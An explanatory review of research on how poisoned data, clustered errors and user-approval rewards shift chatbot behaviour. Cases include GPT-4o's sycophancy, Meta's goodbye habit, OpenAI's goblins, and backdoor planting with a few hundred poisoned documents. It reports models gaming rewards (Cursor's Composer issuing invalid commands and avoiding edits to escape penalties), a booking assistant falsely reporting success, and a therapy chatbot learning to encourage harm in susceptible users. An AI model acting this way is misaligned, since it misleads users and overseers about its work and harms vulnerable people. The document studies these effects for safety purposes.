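Adding good data can strengthen the effect of bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes bad examples that had little effect on their own, but from which a model learned a hidden behaviour once the researchers added similar good examples. This happened only if the bad examples shared an identifying feature that the good ones lacked. In the bad examples alone, the feature and the task always occur together, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, so the data don't show which of them goes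 with the bad behaviour. Good examples of the same task without the feature show that the bad behaviour goes with the feature, and the model learns to misbehave when the feature is present.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, which they trained on mislabelled digits that shared a visual mark. Adding correctly labelled digits without the mark made the classifier six times as likely to repeat the error on other digits with the mark. Good data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the bad data, and some minimum number of bad examples was always necessary. The language models were small and the researchers constructed the data for the experiments, so it is uncertain how often this happens by accident.

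This could happen if a company combines data from several suppliers. Suppose one supplier's answers are careless and its questions all start with the same heading. The other suppliers' good answers would help a model associate carelessness with that heading. A developer who tested the careless batch separately might find little wrong with it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such identifying features before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

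### Bad text in pretraining

The size of pretraining datasets may not protect much against bad text, even though a given amount makes up a smaller share of the data than it would in fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 deliberately poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked regardless of how much clean data there was, so the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share.

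Text doesn't have to be false to affect a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that pretraining text about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models more or less aligned depending on how it portrays AI. The paper's test questions seem to measure something close to emergent misalignment, because models fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples also did much worse on them.

Removing all unpleasant text may not be the best response. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that more toxic text in pretraining can make a model's representation of toxicity more distinct from its other features. This might make toxicity easier to suppress later. These results concern planted documents, toxic language and writing about AI, so they are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary low-quality text such as spam, careless posts and outdated facts.

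### Accidental errors in real datasets

The error rates in some real datasets, such as 12% for ImageNet labels and 62% for database questions, are as high as the shares of bad data that caused misalignment in experiments. These rates alone don't show that the datasets are dangerous, because the audits counted wrong labels and faulty queries, while the experiments mostly used deliberately bad advice or insecure code.

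The character calculation predicts that honest mistakes do much less harm. A helpful assistant sometimes makes them too, so r is close to 1 and the threshold approaches 100%. OpenAI's weak results with human-written mistakes and the finding that false statements do less harm when the model represents them as true both fit this prediction.

However, accidental errors can cluster. One hurried annotator, outdated source or faulty conversion program can produce hundreds of similar mistakes in a single subject. These mistakes may share a feature that a model can use to learn when to repeat them, and correct data without that feature would help it learn the difference. Careless answers can also be confident and clearly wrong, qualities that Paulo and colleagues associated with greater influence.

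None of these experiments directly compares scattered errors with clustered ones. A suitable test would train one model on data with honest mistakes spread evenly throughout, a second on data with the same mistakes in the same numbers concentrated in one source, and a control model on corrected answers. It would also need questions that resemble the faulty source, because general questions could fail to reveal misconduct that appears only in that context.

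## Have chatbots in public use changed for these reasons?

Faulty rewards have changed the behaviour of several chatbots and programming assistants in public use. OpenAI and Cursor have each traced unwanted behaviour to rewards that favoured the wrong thing, and Meta produced such behaviour in a controlled test with real users. The cause of the best-known case, the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, is harder to identify because the company changed several things at once. Nobody has shown that faulty training data caused ChatGPT's supposed decline in 2023.

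### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for this eagerness to please.

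OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning, with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot use details from a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

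A simple calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can tip the balance together. Suppose user ratings have weight w in the total reward and the main signal has weight 1 − w. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Then

reward for the frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

reward for the flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer earns more once w is above one third. Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight to user ratings would do no harm separately, but would favour flattery in combination. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

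OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It reports no comparison between versions trained with and without the new reward, so the share of the flattery that came from ratings is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from a few days earlier, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so earlier versions may have learned from them too.

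Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a more definite cause. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times and report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding supports the company's account but comes from the same internal investigation.

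OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it because of those results. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win those ratings was likely to do well.

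OpenAI edited the chatbot's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the flattery, and started restoring an earlier version the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The April changes therefore can't explain all of the flattery.

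### Why approval is systematic noise

A thumbs-up is a wrong label only if the developer wants something other than users' approval. For example, if the aim is to benefit users rather than just please them, a thumbs-up for praising a bad business plan is a false positive. Such errors are systematic because they depend on whether the answer agrees with the user.

Experiments support the claim that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers higher and trusted them more, even though these answers made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

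Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. A language model flagged those in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common reason was that the chatbot had validated what the user already believed. Severe distortion of beliefs was a risk in only 0.076% of conversations, but flagged conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The flags are rough. In the main check on the model, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels.

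*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such ratings change a chatbot. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the original model's answers. Let q be the share of answers that agree with the user. For a small amount of training, the covariance works out as

change in q ∝ q(1 − q) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of other answers)

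A chatbot trained on user ratings will agree with users more often if agreeing answers get higher ratings on average, even if frank answers are often rated higher. Careless clicks mostly cancel out in these averages, but a preference for agreement does not. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and ratings from that many people would measure the bias more precisely without removing it.

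Users can also stay attached to a model that its maker considers too agreeable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that people protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, so the protesters may not have been typical users.

### Meta's test with real users

Meta has run a controlled comparison of the kind missing from the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would react to an answer from Meta's chatbot with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

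| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the estimates are rough. The published margins of error range from 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger one.

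The chatbot learned to end conversations because people often give a heart as they leave, which made answers containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example, the version with the smaller weight answered a user's greeting with a goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" at every turn when a message was unclear. As with the coin in CoinRun, the training data did not separate the intended goal (a satisfied user) from something that accompanied it (the end of a chat).

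The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and tended to penalise justified refusals. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to limit the damage.

A chatbot learns different things from approval depending on when people give it. Meta's versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, while OpenAI's testers found the April version of GPT-4o too prone to keep talking.

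### Models that single out susceptible users

Average ratings can hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round they treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

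In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, drugs or theft. Some users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. When all users rated answers this way, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the behaviour, although its original safety training had taught it not to.

The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The chatbot could see a profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. If a chatbot harmed every susceptible user and nobody else, only 2% of its conversations would be harmful, so an average over all users would barely change.

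Such a small group is enough for the same reason that wrong labels for a rare dialect can make a message filter misclassify messages in that dialect. Susceptible users usually rate the harmful answer higher, whatever the other 98% prefer.

The cue that identifies susceptible users can be arbitrary. In one variant, susceptible users differed from the others only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, half the users were susceptible but all began with identical information, so the model had to identify the susceptible ones from their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with other users.

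Harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others, but scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity frequently changed little. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Filtering the training data with a second language model worked better, but had a side effect in one setting. A booking assistant whose tool always failed had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped making this false claim and began to talk users out of booking.

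All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues aim to show that such behaviour can arise, not how often it does. Their experiment shows that the good average results in OpenAI's A/B test could not have ruled out GPT-4o singling out some users, but it doesn't show that this happened.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

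The first big dispute about a changing chatbot concerned GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models behind ChatGPT. In the original test, GPT-4 judged whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It was correct 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

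However, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, the models were equally bad at the task and had only changed their default guess. They argue that a chatbot gets its abilities from pretraining, which companies rarely repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes how it behaves.

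Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and in June it classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

The two teams' results for March differ largely because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If the March version's results on the primes were the same as before, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. A model could do that by answering "composite" for numbers with easy factors and "prime" for the rest, so the March version's score is weak evidence that it could test whether a number was prime.

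Even so, the June version had largely stopped reasoning step by step when asked to. Its answers averaged four characters, usually just "yes" or "no", compared with 638 for the March version. Writing out the steps had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version also left out the steps on a second mathematical task, where accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between the two versions. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the steps had disappeared, and suggested that slightly different prompts could still bring out the model's abilities.

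Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the test shows changed behaviour rather than lost ability, but a user who kept the same prompt still got worse answers. The cause remains unknown. They speculate that fine-tuning may have included more questions about primes for one version and more about composites for another. Such a skew in the data would not require any wrong labels.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a particular reward. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

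OpenAI found the source after the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers. Engineers compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

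This reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet during training mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one condition to the other. It also found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, so a feedback loop probably contributed. OpenAI does not describe a training run without the faulty reward, which would have been a stronger test. But the finding that the reward favoured creatures is direct evidence, and more specific than anything OpenAI has published about GPT-4o.

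### Products retrained several times a day

Cursor's programming assistants learn from their users much faster than ChatGPT does. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

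expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

If users accept every good suggestion but also carelessly accept 10% of bad ones, p reaches the 25% threshold when only about 17% of suggestions are good. The model would interrupt users with bad code more often, but it would still rank its suggestions correctly.

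*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways in which Composer, a Cursor model that can be updated every five hours, learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

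Cursor argues that real users make such exploits easier to catch, because people who want to get work done will not put up with them. This is plausible for broken commands, which are an obvious nuisance, but less convincing for flattery, which users may enjoy. Cursor also measures whether edits stay in the user's code, and a version of Composer trained on live use improved this measure by 2.28%. An edit that stays is probably better evidence that the model helped than a thumbs-up, though bad code can also stay.

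### Training, instructions or memory?

A chatbot's behaviour can change overnight without any training. Companies put hidden text, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and editing it can change how a model behaves while its parameters stay the same. OpenAI first responded to its chatbot's flattery in April 2025 by editing the system prompt. The parameters changed only when it began restoring the older version of the model the next day.

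The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models changed through both instructions and training. When OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less because it no longer received that personality's instructions. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so its habit must have come from training, which had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore told the model to avoid goblins in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that lets users remove this instruction.

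Memory can make a chatbot respond differently to two people even when the model's parameters are the same. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The simplest way to check whether training changed a chatbot's behaviour is to give the old and new parameters the same prompt, with no memory. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they sent identical questions to dated versions of GPT-4 outside the ChatGPT website, so the change they found was probably due to training.

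### How the cases fare on the tests for a changed objective

| Case | How quickly it appeared | Errors lean one way while skills remain? | Spread beyond the original setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Over at least two updates, with a jump in April 2025 | Yes, judging by OpenAI's tests | Unclear |
| Meta's goodbyes | In one training run | Partly, as helpfulness fell | Yes, to the middle of conversations |
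| Simulated therapy chatbot | In a few rounds of training | Yes | Yes, often to other settings |
| GPT-4's prime numbers | Between March and June 2023 | Yes, but the model also stopped reasoning | The short answers did |
| Goblins | Over several releases | Yes | Yes, to answers without the Nerdy instructions |
| Composer's avoidance of penalties | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

None of these accounts includes the intervention test, which would suppress a pattern of activations and check whether the habit disappears. Changing the reward did stop Composer's habits, which shows that the reward caused them but not how the model represented them.

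The simulated therapy chatbot is the strongest candidate for a changed objective. It gave different people whichever advice earned the higher rating, and this tendency carried over to other settings. Composer's habits also raised its reward, but only in narrow circumstances. The mentions of goblins were consistent and spread widely, but they are better described as a habit of style because they affected how the model phrased its answers, not what it recommended. GPT-4's default guess about primes resembles a shifted threshold more than a changed objective.

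GPT-4o falls somewhere in between. Its flattery was consistent and affected the advice it gave, which suggests more than a change of style. But editing the system prompt removed much of the flattery within hours, so the model could still give franker answers when instructed to.

Gradual changes were harder to notice than sudden ones. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days, but the version it restored was also too flattering. Mentions of goblins became more common for months before anyone found the cause, and no test score fell in that time. A developer who compares each release only with the one before it can miss gradual changes, so it helps to keep an old version for comparison.
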